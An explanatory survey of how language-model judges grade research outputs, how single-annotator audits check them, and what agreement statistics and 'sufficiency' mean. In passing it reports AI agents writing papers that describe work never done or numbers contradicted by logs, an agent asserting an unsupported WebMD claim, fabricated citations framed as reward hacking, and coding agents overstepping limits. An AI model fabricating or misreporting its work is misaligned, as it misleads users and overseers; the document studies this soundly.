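# Language models as judges of research outputs, and what an audit by one annotator can show

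## How a language model grades research outputs and how people check it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write literature reports, rerun published experiments in code and draft papers of their own. People cannot read all of this research, so researchers use other language models for much of the grading. A language model prompted to grade an output is called a *judge*. The practice became common in 2023 as a cheap way to score chatbot answers, and developers now use judges' grades to rank systems and select training data.

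A language model judge can be wrong. To find out how often, researchers usually have people grade some of the same outputs and compare the grades. Often only one person does this, and the result then depends a good deal on who that person is and what they saw before grading.

### What a judge receives and what it returns

At minimum, the prompt contains an instruction and the output to be graded. Most prompts add a rubric, a written list of the criteria the output should meet. Some add the sources the output relies on, or a reference answer to compare it with. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, taken from an earlier survey, as having four inputs: the type of evaluation (one item alone, a pair, or a longer list), the criteria, the item itself and any references. The model returns a result, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes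 with feedback on how to improve the item.

Grading can be very simple. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the judge's prompt contains a user's question, a single criterion and a report. The judge must use no other criteria and give a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

A score like that is one of three common kinds of result. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) also use scores to grade investment reports. Their scale has four steps, from poor to excellent, because they expect people and models to grade more consistently on a coarse scale.

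Some judges grade each criterion as pass or fail. The judge in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research reports on practical everyday and work questions, does this, and a formula then divides the total weight of the passed criteria by the total weight of all the criteria to get a score. A report that passes two criteria with weights 3 and 2 and fails a third with weight 1 gets 5/6. *Idea2Plan* (2025) grades research plans in much the same way, using lists of yes-or-no questions.

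The third kind is a preference. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge reads two reports of research that AI systems carried out by themselves and picks the better one.

To check a cited claim, a judge needs the source in its prompt or a way to fetch it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim, cited to a calculus textbook, that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The textbook defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails the test of factual support even though the source is on the right topic. A judge that saw only the claim and the link would have to rely on what it learned about calculus in training.

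The most elaborate prompts include a whole project. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents (language models that can run code and search the web) to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received each new paper with its code, its execution logs and two rubrics. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the judge marked each rubric item as pass, fail or undetermined, with a written justification and pointers to the evidence. It graded each paper four times, and the benchmark merged the four runs into one verdict.

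Those item-level answers are then used to decide whether the work meets three conditions: being honest, complete, and sufficient. Work is sufficient if it meets the standard that a scientist in the field had set. Under the strict rule, a paper must pass every item to meet a condition, while a looser rule requires 90% of them. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions under the strict rule. The researchers choose between the rules, and their choice can turn a fail into a pass even if the judge grades every item the same way.

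### Why people read only a sample

Grading research by hand is slow. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can replicate published AI research, and in its preliminary trials expert graders needed tens of hours per paper. Haque and colleagues estimate that one investment report takes each annotator tens of hours.

Rubrics account for some of the grading workload because they split each report into many small questions. The validation study in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports, produced 3,695 rubric decisions from 12 reports, or about 300 per report. At that rate, a thousand reports would require about 300,000 decisions.

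Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied how often language models invent references. Software looked up the citations in bibliographic and legal databases, and a judge with web search then ruled on the 31,980 that the software had marked as fabricated or could not verify. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 2,600 hours. For comparison, the judge in *Into the Unknown* processed all 135 papers in about 63 hours.

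Several of the errors that judges make are systematic, so their speed alone is not enough reason to rely on them. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers. After the two answers swapped places, the judges kept their verdict only 64.8% of the time on average. In 15.0% of comparisons the judge picked whichever answer came first, both times, and in 4.2% it picked whichever came second. Judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a writer from its own model family, the judge favoured the family's answers by 5 to 11 percentage points. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the effect of formatting by offering the same content in markdown and as plain prose. Two annotators chose the formatted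 version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The size of these errors varies a great deal with the model and the set-up. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models from the spring of 2026, and found order effects that ranged from almost nothing to severe, but hardly any effect of length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found neither length bias nor family bias in judges that marked exam answers against a detailed rubric. That is encouraging for research reports, which judges often grade by rubric and one at a time, so that order cannot matter. The result may not carry over, though, because research reports, unlike exam questions, usually have no official answer.

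### The people who check the judge

In *Into the Unknown*, the scientist whose paper the agents were following up set the grading conditions. A language model drafted the rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists then made 112 edits across the project.

An *annotator* is a person who labels items that the judge has also graded. The judge's verdict counts as right only if it matches the annotator's label, which is called the *reference label*. This holds even when the annotator has made a mistake, which causes most of the difficulty with small checks. An *audit* consists of having one or more annotators label some of the items the judge has graded, then comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts.

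In a single-annotator audit, one person supplies every reference label. Naboulsi ran one on the citation judge and lists it as a limitation, because one person's labels can't be used to measure how much two people would have agreed.

*Blind labelling* means that the annotator chooses a label without knowing the judge's verdict or which system produced the item. A study can hide one of these without hiding the other. The annotators in *GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, used an interface that hid the verdict of the tool under test. Lee and colleagues instead hid which system wrote each paper, by removing the agents' names and presenting the AI-written papers in random order to the scientists who checked their grading.

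In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read anonymised reports alongside the judge's scores and reasoning, and marked each score as reasonable or unreasonable. They judged 97.5% of the scores reasonable. That figure measures how often people accept a grade they have been shown, and it may well be higher than the rate at which the same annotators would have given that grade on their own.

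Some evidence suggests that a judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues gave annotators only the judge's explanation and asked which answer it favoured. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the annotators identified that mistaken verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%. An annotator who reads the explanation before labelling therefore sees only the case for the judge's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

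*Adjudication*, if it happens at all, is the last step. After two or more annotators label an item independently, a stated procedure settles the final label. The annotators might discuss the item until they agree, or a senior reader might decide. In review, by contrast, a second person checks a label that the first has already given. *PRIMEAPE* used review, with one annotator labelling each pair and then the project's lead or a fellow annotator checking the submission. Review can catch slips, but it does not produce a second independent label, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure agreement between annotators on their preference labels.

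### A running example

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 research reports, each as sufficient (good enough for some stated purpose) or insufficient. At ten hours a report, the low end of the figures above, reading them all would take one person about five years. So one annotator reads a random 100 and labels each sufficient or insufficient, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which system wrote which report.

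The judge and the annotator agree that 60 reports are sufficient and 25 are insufficient. The judge alone rates another 10 sufficient, and the annotator alone rates another 5 sufficient.

| | Annotator: sufficient | Annotator: insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: sufficient** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Judge: insufficient** | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The table records the judge's and the annotator's verdicts on each report, but not which verdict is correct. The 10 and the 5 are therefore counts of disagreements, not necessarily of the judge's mistakes. For example, the judge might pass two reports that the annotator fails. In the first, the judge missed that a cited textbook contradicts the claim, and the annotator caught it. The second report is sound, but the annotator misread a table. Both reports would be counted in the 10.

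The uneven split, 10 against 5, does not settle the question either, because a lenient judge or a strict annotator would explain it equally well. There is precedent for a lenient judge in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where researchers and a judge both ruled on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of their disagreements, the judge passed the claim and the researchers did not.

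The judge and the annotator may both be wrong about some of the 85 reports on which they agree, because they can miss the same fault, especially when neither has the material that would reveal it. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check, most often because they described work that no one had done or gave numbers that the recorded evidence contradicted. The judge in that study had the logs, but a person or a judge with only the finished papers could not have noticed many of these failures. If the 1,000 reports contain similar faults, some may be in the 60 reports that both the judge and the annotator passed.

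Researchers summarize tables like this one with statistics such as Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce), sensitivity (how often the judge passes sufficient reports), and specificity (how often it fails insufficient ones). All of these come from the same four counts, so they contain no information beyond those counts.

The annotator read 100 of the reports and never opened the other 900. Because the 100 were drawn at random, they can represent the rest, though another random 100 would have given somewhat different counts. Another annotator reading the same 100 would very likely have produced different counts too, and the table doesn't show how different.

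## What agreement figures between a judge and a human measure

Some figures calculated from the four counts in the running example (60, 10, 5 and 25) change when the proportion of sufficient reports changes, even if the judge is as good as before.

### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

*Percent agreement* is the share of reports on which the judge and the annotator gave the same verdict:

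agreement = (60 + 25) / 100 = 85%

Some of this would happen by luck. The judge passed 70% of the reports and the annotator passed 65%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of the reports and both would fail 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%, so they would agree on 56%. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining 44 points that the judge and the annotator achieved:

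kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Both figures stay the same if the judge and the annotator swap places. *Sensitivity* and *specificity* do not, because they take the annotator's labels, mistakes included, as the truth:

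sensitivity = 60 / (60 + 5) = 92%

specificity = 25 / (25 + 10) = 71%

The judge passed nearly every report that the annotator thought sufficient, but it also passed 10 of the 35 that the annotator thought insufficient. The 85% agreement figure alone does not show this difference between the two groups.

The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to show how uncertain a proportion is when it comes from a random sample. For a proportion p observed in n items, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

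(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Kappa isn't a simple proportion, so its interval below comes from the usual large-sample formula instead.

| Figure | Reports it rests on | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| Sensitivity | 65 | 92% | 83% to 97% |
| Specificity | 35 | 71% | 55% to 84% |
| Kappa | 100 | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.82 |

The interval for specificity is twice as wide as the one for agreement because it rests on only 35 labels. The judge might catch anywhere from little more than half of insufficient reports to five in six. Halving that interval would take about four times as many insufficient reports, which means reading about 400 randomly chosen reports, or 4,000 hours of work at ten hours each. The interval would be much wider if insufficient reports were rarer. If only five of the 100 reports had been insufficient and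 the judge had marked four of them insufficient, it would run from 38% to 96%.

### Scores and rankings

When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, researchers often report a *rank correlation*, which measures whether the judge and the annotator put the items in the same order. For Spearman's version, they replace each score with its rank and take the difference d between the two ranks of each item:

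ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If some scores are tied, they compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the ranks instead.

Suppose an annotator scores five reports 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and the judge scores the same reports 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Both rank the reports in the same order, so the rank correlation ρ is 1, although they disagree on the score of every report. With a pass mark of 6, the judge would pass all five reports and the annotator only one. A rank correlation is therefore poor evidence of how well a judge decides whether work is sufficient.

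One example is *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), in which three law students and three LLM judges rated how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On conciseness, scored from 1 to 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar rank correlations with the students' average (0.24 and 0.28). But Claude's scores averaged 0.54 points below the students', and DeepSeek's averaged 0.44 points above.

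Three other coefficients appear often in validation studies. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for chance agreement among three or more annotators, which it estimates from their pooled labels. *Krippendorff's alpha* compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing labels and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. *Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, so that the estimate stays low when one label is much more common than the other.

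### When one label dominates

Suppose the judge in the running example keeps its sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 71%, but grades a batch in which 95% of the reports are sufficient instead of 65%. Agreement rises from 85% to 91%, because the judge is better at recognising sufficient reports than insufficient ones and the batch contains more of them. Kappa falls from 0.66 to 0.41, because two raters who pass nearly everything would agree on 85% of the batch by chance.

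Raina and colleagues' study contains an extreme example, although it concerns agreement among people. The law students marked whether each of four steps in the court's legal test was present in each of GPT-5.4's answers. They were unanimous on all but 11 of the 240 items, and pairs of students agreed 97% of the time on average, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.14.

The averages and spreads in the study imply that only 13 of the 720 individual labels were "absent". At that rate, chance agreement is 96.45%. Observed agreement was 96.94%, so kappa is (96.94 − 96.45) / (100 − 96.45), or 0.14.

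Raina and colleagues are only partly right to call the low kappa an artefact of these lopsided labels and conclude that agreement was strong. Each of the 11 disputed items needs at least one of the 13 "absent" labels. That leaves two, too few for all three students to have marked the same step absent. The labels are good evidence that the students could recognise a step that was there, but almost no evidence that they would agree on a missing one.

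The same applies to the judges, which matched the students' labels on this question 96% to 98% of the time. A program that answered "present" every time would have matched 98% of the individual labels and 99% of the majority labels.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents that overstep their limits, one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 with human labels on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper attributes these low scores mostly to rarity. But if the human and the judge each flag one run in 100, and not the same one, agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01, even though the judge has missed the only violation. A kappa near zero can mean that the judge is useless on the rare class or that there were too few cases to tell, and readers need the counts to find out which.

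Some researchers switch to AC1 for this reason. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses it to evaluate language models that decide which papers belong in a literature review. On the law students' labels, AC1 would be 0.97, compared with the earlier 0.14. AC1 is high here for the same reason that raw agreement is, and it doesn't show whether anyone can spot a missing step either. The screening study also counts "lost evidence", the relevant papers that a model excludes. For a review that must not miss relevant papers, this count is more useful than any agreement coefficient.

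*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a judge by the average of its sensitivity and specificity. In the running example this average is 82%, and it stays at 82% in the batch with 95% sufficient reports because it doesn't depend on the mix of sufficient and insufficient reports. It doesn't solve the shortage of data, though, since half of it is still estimated from however few insufficient reports the annotator found.

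### Samples balanced on the judge's verdicts

To find more insufficient reports than random sampling would yield, researchers often sample equal numbers of reports that the judge passed and failed. They use the judge's verdicts because these are available for all 1,000 reports before the annotator labels any.

Suppose the judge passed 700 reports and failed 300, and the annotator reads 50 from each group. At the rates in the original table, the annotator would confirm about 43 of the passes (86%) and 42 of the fails (84%). These percentages are direct estimates of how often the judge's passes and fails are right.

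It does not give sensitivity or specificity directly. Calculated straight from the sample, they would be 43/51 (84%) and 42/49 (86%), and the judge would look about equally good at recognising both kinds of report. The sample contains too many of the judge's fails, so each label needs a weight. A passed report stands for 700/50 = 14 reports and a failed one for 300/50 = 6:

| | Annotator: sufficient | Annotator: insufficient |
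|---|---|---|
| **Judge: sufficient** | 43 × 14 = 602 | 7 × 14 = 98 |
| **Judge: insufficient** | 8 × 6 = 48 | 42 × 6 = 252 |

Sensitivity is now 602/650 (93%), specificity is 252/350 (72%) and overall accuracy is 854/1,000 (85%), all close to the figures from the random sample.

Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. Medical researchers use it when only some of the tested patients have their diagnosis confirmed, as *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) explains. It works only if the choice of whom to check depends on recorded facts, such as the test result, and not on the unknown true diagnosis. An annotator who picked out reports that looked doubtful would violate this condition, and weighting by verdict could not correct the resulting bias.

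*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge that marks AI agents' answers to long series of data-analysis questions. Three annotators labelled a balanced sample of 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each labelled a different 150, so the study amounts to three single-annotator audits. The labels matched the judge's verdicts on 419 answers (93%), with a kappa of 0.86. The judge passed 22 answers that the annotators marked wrong and failed 9 that they marked right.

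Xu and colleagues describe the sample as 225 passes and 225 fails, though their table of counts adds up to 229 and 221. By the table's counts, a pass was right 90% of the time (207/229) and a fail 96% of the time (212/221). Calculating sensitivity and specificity also requires the judge's pass rate on the whole benchmark. That rate averaged about 41% across the five AI models tested, but it varied a lot and was only 10.5% for GPT-5.4 on sports data.

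| | Straight from the sample | Reweighted to a 41% pass rate | Reweighted to a 10.5% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 94% | 72% |
| Specificity | 91% | 93% | 99% |

For the benchmark as a whole, reweighting changes little, because 41% is not far from the sample's half. In the last column sensitivity drops to 72%, because the judge fails nearly everything and the 4% of its fails that are wrong make up a large share of the few correct answers. That column assumes that the judge's passes and fails are as reliable on sports data as elsewhere, which the audit is too small to confirm.

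The weights can also become very uneven. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), one clinician checked a panel of five language model judges that had decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. The 32 cases came in roughly equal numbers from four groups, defined by whether two matching systems had agreed with the panel. This concentrated the clinician's time on contested cases, but the group in which both systems agreed with the panel made up 82% of all cases and only a quarter of the sample. After reweighting, each of the roughly eight cases from that group moves the estimated agreement by about 10 percentage points. The 32 labels therefore estimate overall agreement about as precisely as 12 cases drawn at random would.

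### Why a judge can match a group better than its members match each other

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) had three annotators rate each of 198 chatbot answers. For how technical the language was, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the annotators' average, while pairs of annotators had a correlation of only 0.34 with each other. For helpfulness, the figures were 0.43 and 0.15. The judge was compared with an average of several people, but each annotator was compared with one other person, so the judge's higher correlations don't show that it is better than a person at this task.

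An average of several people is steadier than any one of them, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose k annotators' scores have the same spread and correlate with each other at r. Averaging leaves the covariance between the judge's scores and theirs unchanged but shrinks the spread of the human scores. The judge's correlation with the average is therefore its typical correlation with one annotator multiplied by

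√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With three annotators and r = 0.34, this factor is 1.33. It would also apply to a person, so a fourth annotator compared with the average of the other three should reach about 0.34 × 1.33 = 0.46 on technicality and, by the same calculation, 0.23 on helpfulness. The judge still scores higher, but averaging accounts for about half of its apparent lead on technicality and a quarter on helpfulness. Abeliuk and colleagues also suggest averaging as the likely explanation.

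Averaging can reverse a comparison. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, one judge and one annotator had a correlation of about 0.65, below the 0.71 between two annotators. The average of three judges and the average of three annotators had a correlation of 0.78, which *M-GATE* describes as at least as high as the agreement among the annotators. But applying the formula once to the judges and once to the annotators raises 0.65 to 0.77 without any judge improving. The averages of two separate panels of three annotators should have a correlation of about 0.88, so in a fair comparison the judges still agree with the annotators less than the annotators agree with each other.

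A fairer test compares the judge and each human with the same kind of average. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared each of 36 participants with the average of all the others. Its GPT-5 judge correlated more strongly with the group's average than 29 of the 36 did, and it tracked that average about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen participants.

Agreement on fixed labels also depends on the reference, much as it does for scores. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) kept the models' outputs the same and changed only the reference, from individual coders to the majority vote of three. The models generally agreed more closely with the majority vote than with individual coders.

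An audit by one annotator doesn't get this boost. The judge's 0.57 would be about 0.43 if it were measured against only one of Abeliuk and colleagues' annotators. So the same judge can have a low figure against one annotator and a higher one against a panel.

### What "substantial agreement" cannot decide

Many papers describe kappa values using labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these cut-offs. Another statistician, Joseph Fleiss, instead called values from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good".

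The running example's kappa of 0.66 is "substantial" on the first scale and "fair to good" on the second. Its interval, 0.50 to 0.82, includes values from three of Landis and Koch's bands. The same judge's kappa drops to "moderate" in the batch where 95% of reports are sufficient.

Choices in the analysis can also move a result between bands. In the clinical trial study, the clinician reconsidered the disagreements after seeing the panel's reasoning and marked ten as ambiguous. Counting each of these as half an agreement gave a reweighted kappa of 0.67, while counting each as a full agreement gave 0.97.

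The level of agreement reported also depends on the choice of coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a set of psychiatric diagnoses for which kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using these bands for AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's.

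Even a precise kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the 10 and the 5 in the running example were swapped, kappa would still be 0.66, but the judge would pass half as many insufficient reports. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (*Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, 2026) had two annotators check a judge of meeting summaries on 741 facts. The judge's kappa with the annotators ranged from 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the criterion. Where the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had been too lenient 87% to 94% of the time. The researchers stratified this sample by verdict, so the exact percentages would change after reweighting. Because of this leniency, they treat the judge's scores as upper bounds.

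Whether a judge is good enough depends on the consequences of its mistakes. In the running example, the annotator rejected 10 of the 70 reports that the judge passed. If the judge passes 700 of the 1,000 reports, the annotator would reject about 100 of them. That may be acceptable to someone choosing which reports to read first, but not to someone who plans to publish all 700 unread.

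## What it means for a research output or its evidence to be sufficient

In the running example, the judge and the annotator each marked 100 reports as sufficient or insufficient. Comparing their verdicts makes sense only if both meant the same thing by "sufficient", which has at least three meanings. It can mean that the supplied material contains enough to answer a question, that the evidence warrants a particular claim, or that the finished output meets the standard set for its use.

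### Three questions that share a word

Whether a text is enough to answer a question depends only on the question and the text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model along with a user's question. They call the documents sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. This definition can be applied without knowing the correct answer, and documents can be sufficient even if the answer they contain is false.

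"Insufficient" describes a claim and its evidence together, because one paper may settle a claim that another leaves open. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, count a claim as supported only if the evidence states it explicitly or it follows directly from the evidence. Evidence can also refute a claim or leave it open.

Retrieved text can be sufficient to answer a question and still contradict the reference answer. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) describe such a case in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, which covers a benchmark about Mexican financial regulation. One reference answer gave a tax amount that a newer rule had replaced, while the retrieved text gave the current amount. Four models gave the current amount and were scored as wrong until an audit found the mistake.

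An output is sufficient for its use if it meets a list of requirements, which no general definition can supply. In *Into the Unknown*, for example, the list came from the conditions a scientist had set for each paper.

An output can appear to complete its task without evidence for its claims. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 220 tasks that involved looking things up on live websites. A judge made three yes-or-no checks on each attempt: whether the answer completed the task, whether the agent had seen the evidence that the task required, and whether this evidence supported the answer's main claims. Google's Gemini agent passed the first check in 83% of attempts, the first two in 70%, and all three in 49%, so about two-fifths of the answers judged to complete the task failed at least one of the two evidence checks. Three annotators reviewed 27 answers that the judge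 had marked as successful but missing required evidence, and all three found evidence missing in 25 of them.

A user asked an agent for the health website WebMD's position on burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition tied to stress. But it had only reached a page of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen. The answer may be true and might satisfy the user, but nothing the agent saw supports it.

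Conversely, a report on a drug might cite good evidence for every claim and still be useless to a doctor because it omits the side effects. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their method, which checks claims one at a time, does not measure whether an article is complete or balanced.

### Insufficient, irrelevant, absent or refuted

The table below shows several ways evidence can fail to support the claim "The school was founded in 1920". The claim, the sentence about Paris and the 1850 date come from examples in Saeed and Razniewski's prompt, and the other evidence is invented.

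| Evidence found | How it bears on the claim | Three-way verdict | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Absent | Insufficient | Search |
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | Irrelevant | Insufficient | Change the search terms |
| "The school is located in Paris and offers art programs." | Right subject, silent on the date | Insufficient | Look for a history of the school |
| "The school's first class graduated in 1924." | Partial: fits the claim but does not establish it | Insufficient | Find one more source |
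| "The school was founded in 1850." | Contradicts it | Refuted | Correct the claim |
| "The school was founded in 1920." | States it | Supported | Keep the claim |

A yes-or-no question about sufficiency is ambiguous when the evidence gives the 1850 date. That evidence is enough to decide whether the claim is true, but it does not support the claim. One annotator could reasonably answer yes and another no.

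Merging "refuted" with "insufficient" can also badly distort a result. Saeed and Razniewski had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, and a judge checked the claims. For articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted 30.5%. A judge that could only answer "supported" or "not supported" would have labeled nearly 32% "not supported", and readers might have taken that for the error rate. Some of the 30.5% may well be false too, but checking against Wikipedia can't show how many.

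Judges can easily mistake missing evidence for contradiction. The LLMpedia prompt therefore tells the judge that missing evidence never refutes a claim, and gives three worked examples. Software also changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

Test results also depend on which kinds of insufficient evidence the test includes. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) used SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and paper abstracts. They trained a small text classifier, DeBERTa, whose only training examples of "not enough information" had a placeholder in place of evidence. The classifier correctly labelled every placeholder in the test but none of 54 harder examples, in which people had confirmed that the evidence was on topic but insufficient.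 It labelled 87% of the harder examples as supported. Training on random, unrelated passages raised its accuracy on them only to 22%.

Those were trained classifiers, not prompted judges. A prompted model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 96% of the hard examples, partly because it overused the label "not enough information", choosing it for 45% of a larger test set in which the true share was 34.5%. Still, the same caution applies to audits of judges. If most of the 35 insufficient reports in the running example were empty or off topic, the judge's specificity of 71% would be weak evidence of how it handles reports that are nearly sufficient.

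### How far two people agree on insufficiency

Qiu and colleagues also checked whether SciFact examples built to be insufficient really were. They took 250 passages that were on the same subject as a claim but, according to the selection rules, did not settle it. Some came from a keyword search, and others from papers linked to the claim. Two annotators independently labelled each example as insufficient, supporting, refuting, ambiguous or unusable. They saw no existing labels or model predictions and did not know how the example had been made.

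The annotators agreed on 236 of the 250 main labels (94.4%). Kappa was 0.73, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.85. After they settled the other 14 together, the final count was 223 insufficient, 14 supporting and 13 refuting, so the selection rules had produced the wrong label 11% of the time.

The 94% agreement is high largely because both annotators called most of the examples (215) insufficient. The published agreement rates imply that both rejected that label for another 22 and disagreed on the remaining 13. So at least one annotator rejected the label for 35 examples, and the two agreed on only 22 of these (63%). For finding mislabelled examples, the 63% matters more than the 94%.

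For the 215 examples that both annotators had called insufficient, they also chose a subtype: the passage was unrelated to the claim, shared only a broad topic with it, came close to settling it, or gave part of what was needed. They agreed on 118 of these examples (54.9%), with a kappa of 0.36 and an interval of 0.27 to 0.45. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring on-topic subtypes. When Qiu and colleagues grouped the subtypes into "hard" and "not hard", agreement rose to 93%.

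The subtypes probably caused disagreement because they differ by degree. Two people can read the same abstract, agree that it does not establish the claim, and still disagree about whether it comes close or provides part of the proof. The boundary between partial and sufficient evidence is also a matter of degree, but the audit tested it only lightly, since just 31 of the 195 hard examples ended up in the "partial" group. The high agreement on main labels shows that people can recognise evidence that falls well short, but it gives weaker support for the conclusion that they would agree on where evidence becomes sufficient.

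### How researchers checked automated sufficiency judges

Joren and colleagues tested judges on 115 labelled pairs of questions and documents, chosen to be difficult. The best judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken. Given instructions and one worked example, it matched 93% of the labels, with a 95% interval of 87% to 96%. The published rates imply that it correctly labelled 58 of the 62 sufficient cases and 49 of the 53 insufficient ones. Without the worked example, it matched 87% of the labels.

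Joren and colleagues call these "gold labels" but do not report how often two people agreed on them. The eight mismatches could be the judge's mistakes, the annotators' mistakes or cases where either label is defensible. In the test of FLAMe, a smaller model that matched 88% of the labels, the prompt printed in the paper swaps the two definitions, so that "sufficient" means the documents are not sufficient. If this isn't a misprint, the model must have relied on the labels' names rather than their definitions.

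In *SkillPager*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a judge to assess a more practical kind of sufficiency. AI agents often rely on "skills", written instructions for particular tasks, and SkillPager selects the parts of a long skill document that a request needs. The judge decides whether the excerpt contains the necessary steps, settings and constraints. It grades each excerpt three times, and the majority verdict becomes the final grade.

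On 96 pairs of requests and excerpts, the judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. Cui and colleagues do not say how many people supplied the labels or whether they had seen the judge's verdicts. Half of the sample consisted of unanimous verdicts and half of 2–1 splits:

| Judge's three votes | Pairs | Matches with human label | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
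| Unanimous | 48 | 41 | 85% | 0.71 |
| Split 2–1 | 48 | 38 | 79% | 0.58 |

A gap of three pairs is too small to establish that split votes mark the borderline cases, though it would make sense if they did. The sample also contains far more splits than the judge normally produces. In one of the paper's experiments only about 10% of verdicts were split, and weighting the two rows to match gives an agreement of about 85%. Kappa adds no information here because the sample has equal numbers of the judge's passes and fails. Chance agreement is therefore 50% whatever the human labels are, and kappa is twice the agreement minus one.

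In SkillPager, the judge found the material sufficient for only 82% of requests even when it received the entire skill document. A language model had written those requests from the same documents, with instructions to stay within their scope. Many requests may have gone beyond the documents anyway, or the judge may have required more detail than the tasks did, and the overall rate cannot distinguish these explanations.

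The LLMpedia check used one human expert, who saw the judge's verdict before agreeing or disagreeing, so the agreement may be higher than blind labelling would have given. The sample had 33 claims for each verdict, all checked against Wikipedia. The expert agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 31 of the "insufficient" ones and 27 of the "refuted" ones. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement on "refuted" verdicts to the difficulty of telling whether a source contradicts a claim or just doesn't address it.

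They also argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the expert's totals were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. But an expert who confirmed 27 refutations cannot have marked only 24 claims as refuted, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. For a further check of 30 claims against other websites, they report 93.3% agreement on "supported" verdicts, which is impossible with ten claims.

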